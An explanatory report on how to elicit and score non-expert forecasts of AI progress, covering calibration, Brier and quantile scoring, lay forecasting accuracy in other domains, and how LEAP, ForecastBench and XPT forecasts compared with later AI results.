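# Eliciting calibrated forecasts of AI progress from non-expert respondents

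## Non-expert forecasts and how they are scored

A lay forecast of AI progress is a prediction of what AI systems will be able to do by some date, made by a person who was not selected for knowledge of AI or a record of accurate forecasting. If the question is precise enough, someone can later compare the answer with the outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) contains a case where this is already possible. The institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of AI experts, the general public and superforecasters, who were among the most accurate participants in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked all three groups how long the longest "80% time horizon" would be by the end of the year. An AI model's 80% time horizon is the length of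 software task, measured by the time a skilled human needs, that the model completes with 80% success. The evaluation organisation METR publishes these measurements in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

The median answer from the public was 3 hours, double the 1.5 hours on record when the survey opened. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

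The public's median forecast was already too low with more than seven months of the year left. Unless METR makes a correction, the final figure can't be lower, so the forecast will remain too low, though we don't yet know by how much. But one outcome above the median is unremarkable, because outcomes should exceed a median forecast half the time. The survey also stayed open for three days after METR's update, so a few respondents may have seen the result before answering. Judging lay forecasts requires many such cases and a way of scoring them.

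### Who the respondents are

"The public" can mean several kinds of people. In a probability sample, the organisers pick people at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population, so everyone has a known chance of selection. The Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel is a probability sample, and it gives the strongest basis for claims about what Americans think. However, its surveys run to ten or fifteen minutes, and nobody can score the answers to its questions about the next twenty years of AI because, as Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, those questions ask for opinions without tying them to a measurable outcome.

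Researchers who want scoreable forecasts often recruit from online panels such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, Prolific or CloudResearch Connect, whose members are paid to do surveys and small tasks. *Eliciting Beliefs as Distributions in Online Surveys* (Leemann, Stoetzer and Traunmüller, 2021) describes many panel members as semi-professional survey takers, perhaps younger and better educated than average. Attention is also a problem. In the paper's experiments with about 3,600 Mechanical Turk workers, roughly 75% answered each of two attention checks correctly, and only about 60% passed both.

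Other surveys use engaged volunteers, such as a 2017 survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, which drew its non-experts from people who had already shown an interest in AI. LEAP's public sample falls between the paid panel and the volunteers. Murphy and colleagues invited about 2,600 people from CloudResearch Connect, mostly those who had stuck with earlier projects lasting several weeks, and about 1,400 took part in the first three surveys. The researchers then weighted the answers to match the US population on age, gender, race, income, education and party. This weighting can't correct for whatever makes a person willing to spend half an hour writing out reasons for $8. In one relevant check, the researchers compared members who had forecast well in other studies with members who had forecast badly, and found that neither group systematically expected more AI progress.

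There are two reasons to ask non-experts for forecasts even when experts are available. First, if people's beliefs about the pace of AI affect which policies they support, it matters whether those beliefs are accurate. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that experts and the public differ in both their expectations and their policy preferences. Experts strongly favour targeted measures such as retraining, while the public also supports a job guarantee and a universal basic income. Second, the combined forecast of many people is often more accurate than most of their individual forecasts, so a large group of non-experts may be worth consulting.

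### Three kinds of answer

In the simplest type of question, respondents give the probability of an event. For example, LEAP asked whether, by a given date, AI would solve or substantially help solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of open problems in mathematics. A respondent might answer 20%, while the outcome can only be yes or no.

Where the outcome is a number, a survey can ask for quantiles, which are values that the respondent thinks the outcome will fall below with a stated probability. LEAP typically asks for the 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles. A respondent who answers 2, 3 and 4.5 hours thinks the true figure is equally likely to be below 2, between 2 and 3, between 3 and 4.5, or above 4.5. This is a difficult task for someone who has never used quantiles. Leemann and colleagues tested it by showing workers 100 made-up local election results from a distribution they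 had chosen, and asking them to describe the spread in one of five formats. In one condition, the true standard deviation was 6.4 percentage points but the quantile answers implied 5.1, so the workers were overconfident. With the other four formats, their ranges were too wide.

A third type of question specifies an achievement and asks what year it will arrive. In the spring 2026 survey, the public's median year for an 80% time horizon of eight hours was 2037. Such an answer is a quantile of the arrival date, but the event may never happen. LEAP's question on artificial general intelligence therefore asks for the probability that it arrives before 2100, and then for the year, assuming it does arrive. Someone who gives an 80% chance of arrival and names 2050 as the median year has given only a 40% chance of arrival by 2050 (50% of 80%), so their overall median is later than 2050.

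Arrival questions pose a more serious problem for early verdicts on AI forecasts, because they resolve soonest when the event comes soonest. If an eight-hour model appears next year, everyone who forecast 2037 will immediately be shown wrong. But if progress stalls, it will take a decade to show that the people who considered 2037 too late were wrong. The 3-hour forecast has the same problem to a lesser extent. Anyone could check it in May only because the outcome had already passed three hours. If the forecast had been too high, nobody would have known until the end of December.

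### Calibration, resolution and bias

A forecaster is calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about 70% of the events they give a 70% probability should happen. If they forecast quantiles, about a quarter of outcomes should fall below their 25th percentiles, about half below their 50th percentiles, and so on.

Resolution is the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. A forecaster has it if the events they give high probabilities happen more often than the events they give low ones, regardless of the exact probabilities.

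Bias is error in one direction, such as probabilities that are too high on average or medians that are consistently below the outcome. It overlaps with poor calibration, but a person can be badly calibrated without being biased. For example, someone might say 90% for events that happen 70% of the time, and 10% for equally many events that happen 30% of the time. This person is overconfident, but the errors cancel out, so the average forecast and the average frequency are both 50%.

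### The Brier score

The usual score for probabilities, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while 50% scores 0.25 either way. The score for a set of questions is the average of the individual scores.

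Squaring the difference has a useful consequence. Suppose a respondent believes the probability is q but states p. The expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The respondent cannot change the second part of the expected score, and the first part is smallest when p equals q. The best policy is therefore to state the probability one believes, since any higher or lower forecast makes the expected score worse. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper.

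The same algebra shows what a score consists of. Sort the forecasts into groups by the probability stated. Let wₖ be the share of forecasts in group k, pₖ the stated probability, qₖ the frequency with which events in that group happened, and b the base rate, meaning the frequency over all the questions. Each group's average score is (pₖ − qₖ)² + qₖ(1 − qₖ), and, as *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives step by step, the average over groups comes to

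Brier score = Σ wₖ(pₖ − qₖ)² − Σ wₖ(qₖ − b)² + b(1 − b).

The first sum is the reliability term. Despite its name, it is higher when forecasts are less reliable, and zero means perfect calibration. The second sum is resolution, which improves the score by lowering it. The last term, uncertainty, depends only on the questions and equals the score of a person who states the base rate every time. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) notes that a forecaster therefore beats the base rate only if resolution is larger than the reliability term.

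For example, Karl and Ruth each answer ten yes/no questions about whether AI models will reach various marks by December, and three of the ten events happen. Karl gives every event a 30% chance. Ruth gives five events an 80% chance and the other five a 10% chance, and all three events that happen are among those she put at 80%.

| Respondent | Forecasts | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
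|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karl | 30% on all ten | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Ruth | 80% on five, 10% on five | 0.025 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.145 |
| Ruth with total certainty | 100% on five, 0% on five | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Ruth after correction | 60% on five, 0% on five | 0 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.12 |

Karl is perfectly calibrated, but his forecasts don't show which events are more likely than others. Ruth said 80% when she should have said 60%, yet she scores much better than Karl because she separated the more likely events from the less likely ones well. If she had sorted the questions the same way but answered 100% and 0%, she would have lost almost all of that advantage.

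Her average forecast was 45% against a base rate of 30%, so she was also biased upwards by 0.15. The square of that bias, 0.0225, makes up most of her reliability term of 0.025. The formula above has no separate term for bias, but *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes* (2021) describes another decomposition, from the psychologist J. Frank Yates, that does. It is useful when a researcher suspects that errors all run in the same direction.

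The last row of the table matters most for improving lay forecasts. A researcher who knew Ruth's habits could lower her score to 0.12 by replacing her 80% with 60% and her 10% with 0%. This is a best case, because the correction uses the answers. Nobody can correct Karl's forecasts this way, because his ten identical numbers don't separate likelier events from less likely ones. Karl also had to know the base rate beforehand, which is a generous assumption about AI, where few kinds of event have a long record.

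Brier scores from different sets of questions aren't comparable, because they depend partly on how uncertain the questions are. Someone who always forecasts the base rate scores 0.25 if half the events happen, but 0.0475 if one in twenty does, with no more skill. Published scores can also depend on how unresolved questions are handled. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) put the same questions about future events to AI systems, superforecasters and 500 members of the public recruited through Prolific and Facebook advertising. It also reports scores for a hypothetical forecaster who always says 50%. This forecaster scores 0.25 on questions about data series such as share prices, but 0.165 on questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, which would be impossible if every outcome were 0 or 1. The study scored unresolved market questions against the previous day's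 crowd forecast, so scores on the market questions partly measure agreement with other people's opinions.

### Scoring quantiles

The corresponding score for a quantile forecast is the quantile loss, or pinball loss. Take a forecast v of the quantile with probability t, and an outcome x. The loss is

t(x − v) if the outcome is above the forecast, and (1 − t)(v − x) if it is below.

For the median, both weights are one half, so the loss is half the distance between the forecast and the outcome. For the 75% quantile, each hour by which the outcome exceeds the forecast adds three times as much loss as each hour by which it falls short. This weighting encourages honest answers. Raising the forecast v by one unit reduces the loss by t if the outcome is higher and increases it by 1 − t if the outcome is lower, so the expected loss is smallest where the chance of a lower outcome is t.

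If the year-end value were 3.1 hours, the respondent who said 2, 3 and 4.5 hours would have losses of 0.275, 0.05 and 0.35, for a total of 0.675. If it were 6 hours, the losses would be 1.0, 1.5 and 1.125, for a total of 3.625.

The loss is measured in the units of the question, which causes trouble with quantities that double repeatedly. If the answer is 6 hours, a median of 3 misses by 3 hours and a median of 12 misses by 6, though each is off by a factor of two. Scoring in raw hours therefore penalizes low guesses less than guesses that are too high by the same factor, while scoring the logarithms penalizes both equally. An honest respondent would give the same quantiles under either method, but the ranking of respondents can change.

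### One person, one forecast, one group

A single forecast cannot show whether a person is calibrated. Events that a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance should still fail to happen about three times in ten. Decomposing the score does not help, because with only one question the base rate is 0 or 1, so resolution and uncertainty are both zero. The formula then attributes the entire score to poor calibration, even if the forecaster is perfectly calibrated.

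Ten forecasts are still too few to judge a person's calibration. Three of the five events to which Ruth gave an 80% chance happened, but a well-calibrated person would see three or fewer happen about 26% of the time. Telling a true 80% from a true 70% with reasonable confidence takes about 64 forecasts at that one level, on independent questions. The members of the public in *ForecastBench* answered 20 questions each. AI questions are also far from independent, since one strong new model can settle several of them in the same week. Pooling many people's answers helps reveal habits they share, but 1,400 answers to one question are still scored against only one outcome.

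Most published lay forecasts are group medians, and a median can be accurate when hardly anyone in the group is. Suppose five people guess 1, 3, 6, 15 and 40 hours, and the answer is 6. The median is exactly right, but four of the five people are wrong by a factor of two or more. Reports sometimes confuse the score of the median forecast with the score of the median participant. In *ForecastBench*, Karger and colleagues give the public a Brier score of 0.107. One sentence attributes this score to the median participant, but the leaderboard lists it as the score of the median forecast. A typical participant could have scored considerably worse.

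The median only works this way if about as many guesses are too high as too low. If everyone underestimated the pace of change in the same way, all five guesses might be half as large, and the median would drop to 3 hours. The guesses would still differ by the same proportions, so nobody could tell from their disagreement that the median was wrong.

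## How accurate non-experts are on questions outside AI

Outside AI, researchers can check thousands of lay forecasts against known results. In these forecasts, non-experts are often fairly good at ranking outcomes by likelihood or numbers by size, but often bad at judging how high the probabilities or numbers should be overall. How far they fall behind experts depends on which of these abilities researchers score.

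### The public against superforecasters and language models

The *ForecastBench* comparison of the public, superforecasters and language models used 200 questions. Some came from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Others concerned data series, such as whether the number of protests in a country would rise by at least 10%. Karger and colleagues report these Brier scores for forecasts made 7 to 180 days ahead:

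| Forecast | Data series | Market questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.096 |
| Public (median) | 0.153 | 0.089 | 0.121 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given current market forecasts and data values | 0.138 | 0.107 | 0.122 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without them | 0.138 | 0.133 | 0.136 |

The overall score is the average of the two columns before it. Another version of the paper gives the public a score of 0.107, and scores change as more questions resolve.

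The public's score is for the median of about 49 answers to each question. A constant 50% forecast scores 0.25. On data series, the public's median improved on that by 0.097 and the superforecasters' median by 0.132, so the public achieved almost three quarters of the superforecasters' improvement. But anyone who knew how often such series rise could beat a constant 50% forecast without thinking about the individual questions.

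The gap between the two groups is statistically clear, but it doesn't measure skill alone. Members of the public had one hour to answer their 20 questions and write down their reasons. The superforecasters had nine days, and about halfway through they began to see and discuss each other's forecasts. However, their median combined only about eight answers per question, so individual mistakes were less likely to cancel out.

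The near-tie between the public and Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024 and no longer describes the best models. After a later Forecasting Research Institute update, one reader noted that nearly every leading model from six months earlier beat the public's median if it could use tools. Another reader objected to comparing a crowd's median with a single model's forecast. The same objection applies to the 2024 result, because the model nearly tied with the combined forecast of dozens of people and so probably did better than most of them individually.

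### Household inflation expectations

Errors in the level are easier to see when the answer is a quantity. The University of Michigan has asked American households about future prices for decades. In the low-inflation years before 2021, the typical household expected more inflation than followed. Households also disagreed with each other much more than professional forecasters did, with some expecting no increase in prices and others expecting increases above 10%.

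Subtracting a fixed amount from the typical answer corrects this persistent bias only while the conditions that produced the bias last. When inflation surged in 2021, households expected too little of it, so the subtraction would have made their forecasts worse.

### Elections

Pollsters normally ask people how they will vote, but they can also ask people who they think will win. In *Expectations*, Rothschild (2012) cites his work with the economist Justin Wolfers, which concluded that the second question draws more information from each respondent. Andreas Graefe, who studies election forecasting, has also found that answers to it predict US presidential elections well.

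A likely explanation is that respondents who state a voting intention report only their own vote, while those who predict the winner can also draw on how their family, friends and colleagues plan to vote. If each of 500 respondents knows how ten other people will vote, and no two respondents know the same people, their predictions could reflect 5,500 votes instead of 500. In practice the gain is smaller, because social circles overlap and friends tend to vote alike.

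Respondents may also predict what they hope for. Rothschild found that for each step up a five-point scale of interest in seeing a film, people forecast about $19.5 million more in box-office revenue. The difference may partly reflect wishful thinking, but fans may also know more about the films they like. In election forecasts, opposing hopes partly cancel out if the sample includes supporters of each side in realistic proportions.

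However, the number of winners a group has picked correctly is a weak measure of its skill. Gelman, Hullman and colleagues (2020), in *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts*, point out that landslides are easy to call, and that picking the winner of a near-tie deserves no more credit than guessing a coin flip. Presidential elections are also so infrequent that an event with a one-in-twenty chance at each should occur only about once in 80 years. Counting state results separately adds less evidence than their number suggests, because forecasting errors are correlated across states. The paper is about statistical forecasts, but the same limits apply to lay ones. Election surveys therefore give good evidence about which question to ask, but much less about whether respondents are calibrated.

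### Results of experiments

Researchers can produce many more test cases by describing an experiment to people and asking them to predict the results. For *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2017) had almost 10,000 Mechanical Turk workers do a deliberately dull task, pressing the "a" and "b" keys alternately for ten minutes and earning a point for each pair. The instructions came in 18 versions, meant to motivate the workers in different ways, such as paying them by the point or comparing them with other workers. The forecasters included 208 academics, 762 Mechanical Turk workers, and several groups of students. They saw the average score for each of three versions and predicted the other 15.

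The academics' forecasts were closer to the true scores than the non-experts', and the Mechanical Turk workers' were the furthest away. But the non-experts were just as good at ranking the versions by how much effort they would produce. DellaVigna and Pope measured this with the rank-order correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ordering and about 0 for a random one. The average individual correlation was around 0.4 for both academics and non-experts. When they averaged each group's forecasts, the correlation was 0.83 for the academics and 0.95 for the Mechanical Turk workers. The difference isn't explained by there being more workers, because the correlation still averaged 0.94 in random samples of 208 workers.

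Forecasts can be too low overall and still rank the versions correctly. If three versions produce 1,600, 1,800 and 2,000 points, someone who predicts 1,400, 1,600 and 1,800 is 200 points too low each time but gets the order and the differences right. A quarter of the Mechanical Turk forecasters had an average prediction at least 200 points below the true average, while almost none of the academics did. DellaVigna and Pope suspect this was partly because the response sliders were centred too far to the left. If so, some of the error in level came from the questionnaire rather than from what the workers believed.

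Non-experts did worse in a second comparison, *Expertise and Prediction Accuracy* (Grewenig, Gründler and colleagues, 2026). In 2020, the researchers asked a representative sample of German adults whether public spending on schools should rise. One group received no information, another learned how much the state already spent per pupil, and a third could click a link to find out. 127 economics professors and 1,024 other adults from the same national survey predicted the share of each group that would favour an increase.

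| Group in the experiment | Actual support | Professors' average forecast | Non-experts' average forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 77% | 65% | 47% |
| Told the spending figure | 59% | 49% | 41% |
| Could look up the figure | 72% | 53% | 40% |

Both groups' forecasts were too low in all three cases, and the non-experts missed by 18 to 32 percentage points. The non-experts also ranked the cases incorrectly, expecting the least support among people who could look up the figure. However, this error is weaker evidence against non-experts' rankings than it appears, because their two lowest forecasts differ by only one point.

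Grewenig and colleagues conclude that the professors also predicted the effects of the information more accurately. This is clearly true for people who were told the figure. Their support was 18 points lower than in the group without information, and the professors' forecasts implied a drop of 16 points, while the non-experts' implied a drop of 6. But the non-experts were closer for people who could look up the figure. The true drop was 5 points, and the non-experts' average forecast implied 7, while the professors' implied 12. As in the key-pressing experiment, the non-experts' biggest error was in the overall level, and it carried over into all their forecasts.

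In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) studied all 100 projects posted between 2020 and 2024 on a platform for predicting research results. The projects received 53,298 forecasts, and 66 of the projects had results available. Academics were only slightly more accurate than non-academics, and expertise in the relevant field didn't improve accuracy. On average, forecasters overestimated the effects of treatments. The small gap between academics and non-academics is encouraging for non-experts, but people who use such a platform probably know more about research than the general public.

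### Ranges that miss the answer

Rothschild also tested whether non-experts know how uncertain they should be. He recruited 249 people, some from Mechanical Turk and the rest mostly students and staff at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. They estimated quantities such as the calories in fast food, concert ticket prices, film revenue and the unemployment rate. Some questions tested general knowledge rather than forecasting.

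About half of the participants gave a number they were 90% sure the answer would exceed, and another they were 90% sure it would stay below. The answer should fall between the two about 80% of the time, but it did so only 60% of the time. The other participants gave a best guess and then divided 100 chances among ranges of values around it. The middle 80% of their distributions contained the answer 58% of the time.

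These results show that the ranges missed the outcome too often, but not why. The ranges may have been too narrow or centred in the wrong place. The table shows how either problem can produce the same 60% success rate, assuming outcomes follow a normal distribution.

| The respondent's 80% ranges | Answer inside | Answer above | Answer below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right centre, right width | 80% | 10% | 10% |
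| Right centre, 34% too narrow | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Right width, centre one standard deviation too low | 60% | 39% | 1% |
| Same low centre, ranges 44% wider | 80% | 20% | less than 1% |

The respondent with the right centre is overconfident and needs wider ranges, while the one with the low centre judges the uncertainty realistically but needs to raise the whole forecast. Widening the second respondent's ranges, as in the last row, would increase the success rate to 80% but hide the problem, which is that nearly all the misses are on the same side. A researcher therefore needs to count misses above and below the range separately.

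Rothschild's data suggest that narrow ranges were a large part of the problem. On the calorie questions, the standard deviation of people's guesses was about 37% of the average guess, but the distributions that individuals gave had standard deviations of only about 22% of their averages. People therefore disagreed much more than their stated uncertainty would suggest. These figures imply that even if the guesses had been centred on the correct answer, only about 55% of individual 80% ranges would have contained it (again assuming normal distributions). The pattern was similar for concert tickets, film revenue and unemployment, but not for petrol prices, where people disagreed less than their ranges implied.

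A group's median guess can be accurate even when its members are overconfident. In the same study, only 24% of individual guesses were closer to the truth than the median guess for that question. Reporting only the median therefore hides the overconfidence, and averaging people's stated ranges understates the forecast's uncertainty.

Non-experts' stated confidence doesn't reliably indicate their accuracy. Grewenig and colleagues found that non-experts who felt more certain made better predictions, and DellaVigna and Pope found the same among Mechanical Turk workers. But in the larger collection of projects that DellaVigna and Vivalt examined, more confident forecasters were less accurate. Rothschild found almost no relationship between stated confidence and accuracy among people answering the same question, but those who gave narrower probability distributions tended to be closer to the truth.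 Respondents' distributions were still too narrow on average, so their widths are better for comparing respondents than for measuring uncertainty. The format of the question can also make ranges wider or narrower.

### When groups of non-experts do well

Lay groups are most useful when their members have relevant knowledge that nobody else has collected. Voters, for example, know how the people around them intend to vote. Respondents in the German survey were predicting the opinions of people like themselves and still underestimated support for school spending by 30 points, so belonging to the population isn't enough. Perhaps few of them had ever discussed school budgets with their friends. They also guessed that the state spent €4,684 per pupil on average, when it spent €7,300, and those with more accurate guesses made better predictions.

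Respondents mostly lack this kind of private knowledge on questions about AI capability. Someone who uses a chatbot at work knows which of their own tasks it handles well, but that is little help in predicting a future model's 80% time horizon. Combining the experiences of a thousand users doesn't determine the answer in the way that counting votes determines an election result.

Frequent feedback helps people learn where their judgments go wrong, but only if it is about the quantity they are forecasting. Shoppers see prices every week, but not the average change across everything households buy, and they remember large increases in food or petrol prices more easily than prices that stay the same. Feedback on AI is worse because people see new products and news stories, but most never see the measurement that a survey question uses, and the question may take a year or more to resolve. Survey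 organisers could partly fix this by sending respondents the results of earlier questions, though annual results would still give them few chances to learn.

A group also needs its members' errors to differ enough to offset each other, as they often did in Rothschild's study. But in the German survey, the average forecast was too low for all three groups, and a larger sample would only have measured the same error more precisely. Questions about AI are vulnerable to this problem because respondents use similar products, follow much of the same news and have little independent evidence to correct a shared impression.

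In the key-pressing experiment, the workers' forecasts were too low on average, but they still put 15 versions of the task in nearly the right order. This suggests that a group's forecasts can be useful even when its members share the same errors. If non-experts judge AI the same way, researchers might learn more by asking them which of several capabilities will arrive first than by asking when each will arrive.

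## What non-experts forecast about AI and what happened

The record of lay forecasts about AI is short, but so far the public has usually underestimated progress on measured capabilities. Experts and superforecasters usually have too, though often by less. The main evidence comes from LEAP, which asks all three groups the same questions.

### The LEAP panel

In 2025, 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public completed at least one of LEAP's first three surveys. Murphy and colleagues looked for experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult. The experts included 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The public group consisted mostly of engaged survey-takers and was reweighted to resemble the US population.

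The groups differed in effort as well as knowledge. The median member of the public spent 29 minutes on a survey, compared with 44 for the median expert and 90 for the median superforecaster. Experts earned about $167 per survey, superforecasters about $83, and the public $8. All respondents saw background information for each question and, where possible, the latest known value.

Murphy and colleagues compared the public with the experts on 68 forecasts where a higher or lower answer clearly meant more AI progress. The public predicted less progress than the experts in 71% of them and more in 21%, with no clear difference in the rest. The 68 forecasts are far from independent, because they come from only 14 questions, many of which had several dates and quantiles. The two groups' forecasts also overlap a lot. Ignoring ties, a randomly chosen expert would give a faster forecast than a randomly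 chosen member of the public only about 58% of the time.

The public did not always forecast the slowest progress. It expected driverless cars to provide 12% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030, less than the experts' 20% but more than the superforecasters' 8%.

### Forecasts and outcomes

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and a LEAP panellist, has checked his own and other people's forecasts against 18 months of results. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) gives several of the outcomes below. "Exceeded" means the result passed the forecast before the question's closing date.

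| Question | Public | Experts | Superforecasters | Result so far | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score by end of 2025 | 27% | 31% | similar to experts | 41% | Resolved |
| Same, by end of 2027 | 38% | 55% | similar to experts | 94% by September 2026, after a revision of the problems | Exceeded |
| Same, by end of 2030 | 50% | 75% | similar to experts | as above | Exceeded |
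| Best LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score by end of 2026 | below 23% | 14% | below 23% | at least 33%, on a changing set of problems | Exceeded |
| Longest 80% time horizon by end of 2026 | 3 hours | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes in May | Exceeded for the public, open for the others |
| First 80% time horizon of eight hours | 2037 | 2030 | 2028 | – | Open |
| US work hours assisted by generative AI, 2025 | – | 4% | – | 5.7% | Resolved |
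| Same, 2030 | 10% | 18% | similar to experts | as above | Open |
| AI beats superforecasters on ForecastBench | 2033 | 2030 | 2028 | "likely parity" in July 2026 | Open |

FrontierMath is a collection of mathematics problems that often take specialists hours or days. When LEAP asked about it in mid-2025, respondents were shown that the best model so far had scored 19%. Google's Gemini 2.5 reached 29% in August, already more than the public expected by the end of the year. By December the best score was about 41%, an increase of 22 percentage points, compared with the 8 predicted by the public and the 12 predicted by experts. The result was above the public's median 75th percentile forecast of 35%, but just below the experts' 41.3%.

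The later FrontierMath results suggest that the forecasts missed by even more, but they're harder to interpret because Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark, has revised the problems. The three difficulty tiers that LEAP asked about now contain 295 problems. Removing or correcting faulty problems can raise scores without any improvement in the models, so a score of 94% may overstate how far the forecasts missed on the original test. The revision doesn't affect the comparison for 2025.

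LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) is a test with a changing set of difficult programming problems. In late 2025, the median expert predicted a best score of 14% by the end of 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. Todd gives 53% as the best score at the end of 2025. He describes his own forecast of 23% for 2026 as well above average for all three groups, so the public's typical forecast must have been below 23%.

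A score of 33% on this test meant solving five problems out of 15. A model that solves such problems 20% of the time would get five or more right in about one attempt in six. The question also asks for the best score by any model, which makes a lucky high score more likely, and forecasters should have allowed for that. Still, the best models had each solved only one problem when LEAP asked, and the rise from one to five is weaker evidence of underlying ability than it might seem. A score of 53% would mean eight problems, which is much harder to attribute to luck.

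The three groups' forecasts of time horizons were close together for the end of 2026 and far apart for later dates. The public's median answers imply that the time horizon would double from 1.5 to 3 hours in about eight months, then take another decade to reach 8 hours, which is less than one and a half further doublings. These medians come from two separate questions, so perhaps few individuals believed in such an abrupt slowdown. But the medians still show that a group can give a reasonable answer about this year without having a consistent view of how fast progress will continue.

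Respondents' forecasts of AI use at work were also too low, but for a different reason. Todd says that most respondents expected 4% for 2025, while the result was 5.7%. The survey had told them that the figure for late 2024 was 2%, so they were predicting that it would double. The researchers who produced that figure later revised their method, which raised the estimate for late 2024 to about 4.1%. If the 5.7% comes from the revised method, use grew by about 40%, and respondents would have overestimated the growth but still forecast too low a figure because the survey gave them too low a starting point.

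Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, while AI experts did somewhat better. The LEAP medians only partly support this ranking, because superforecasters were close to the experts on FrontierMath and gave the highest forecasts for time horizons. Todd also points out that forecasters were generally right not to expect large effects on employment and GDP by now.

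As with the three-hour time horizon, the forecasts for 2027 and 2030 could only be proved wrong this early by being too low. The questions about 2025 resolved on a fixed date, so those forecasts could also have proved too high. The FrontierMath forecast for 2025 is therefore the best evidence in the table that the public underestimated progress in AI capabilities, although it is only one result.

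### Has AI caught up with superforecasters?

LEAP asked respondents when an AI system would beat the superforecasters' median score on ForecastBench. Superforecasters expected this soonest, in 2028, while the public expected it in 2033. When these forecasts were made, AI had already overtaken the public. The public's median forecast had once ranked second on the leaderboard, behind only the superforecasters, but *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that it had dropped to 22nd by October 2025.

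In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* presented evidence that the best AI systems had caught up with superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, combines several models and searches for current information. On questions from prediction markets, it ranked above the superforecasters' median. A test comparing its overall accuracy with that of superforecasters gave a one-sided p-value of 0.41, which means that if the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least that large, in the same direction, about 41% of the time. The test found no clear difference, but it doesn't show that the two are equally accurate.

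Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, had already questioned what such a result would prove. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* responds to the institute's summary of an earlier LEAP survey, published in February 2026. It objects that the superforecasters made their forecasts in a single round in 2024, so AI systems now answer different questions and the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. It adds that many questions concern subjects such as finance, sport and weather, where AI benefits from having more data, and that the institute tests new systems every two weeks, which increases the chance that one of them will come out ahead by luck.

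Good Judgment also pointed to the superforecasters' large lead on market questions, which has since disappeared. But the objection about the old baseline still applies, and the institute lists it as a caveat. It plans to collect new forecasts from superforecasters in autumn 2026. If they confirm that AI is ahead, the public's median forecast will have been about seven years too late and the superforecasters' about two. For now the question is open, because AI has probably matched the superforecasters but hasn't been shown to beat them.

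### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

LEAP's forecasts have had little time to resolve, but the institute also ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) in 2022. In the tournament, 169 experts and superforecasters made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The institute surveyed members of the public separately. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved.

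The public forecast much less accurately than the tournament participants. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* puts the public's accuracy 1.82 standard deviations below that of the median participant, or at about the 3rd percentile on a normal distribution. The most and least accurate groups within the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart. The public's result is more striking because the respondents were educated, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

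On *ForecastBench*, the public came much closer to superforecasters than in the XPT. One likely reason is that *ForecastBench* compares the medians of groups. Its questions also resolved within about six months, while many XPT questions took up to three years. And XPT participants exchanged arguments with each other during the tournament.

The XPT provides little evidence about how the public forecasts AI in particular. The institute reports one overall score for the public and doesn't list the questions the public answered or separate AI from other subjects. The well-known underestimates of AI progress in the XPT came from experts and superforecasters. Superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to four AI results that later occurred, and experts gave 24.6%. Three of the results were scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. The fourth was gold-medal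 performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

Better language models could have produced all four surprises, so they are closer to one large surprise. That makes them weaker evidence of bias than four independent errors in the same direction would be. The same people also overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. So we can't explain the AI errors by saying that forecasters always underestimate new technology.

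Individual experts and superforecasters also failed to beat two mechanical baselines, a no-change forecast that repeats the latest value and a trend forecast that continues the recent trend. Both baselines did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change forecast, but none that it beat the trend forecast.

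No-change and straight-line forecasts perform very differently when AI is advancing quickly. When LEAP first asked about FrontierMath, a no-change forecast for the end of 2025 would have been 19%. The best score had been about 1% in June 2024, so a straight line through those two scores would have reached about 34% by the end of 2025.

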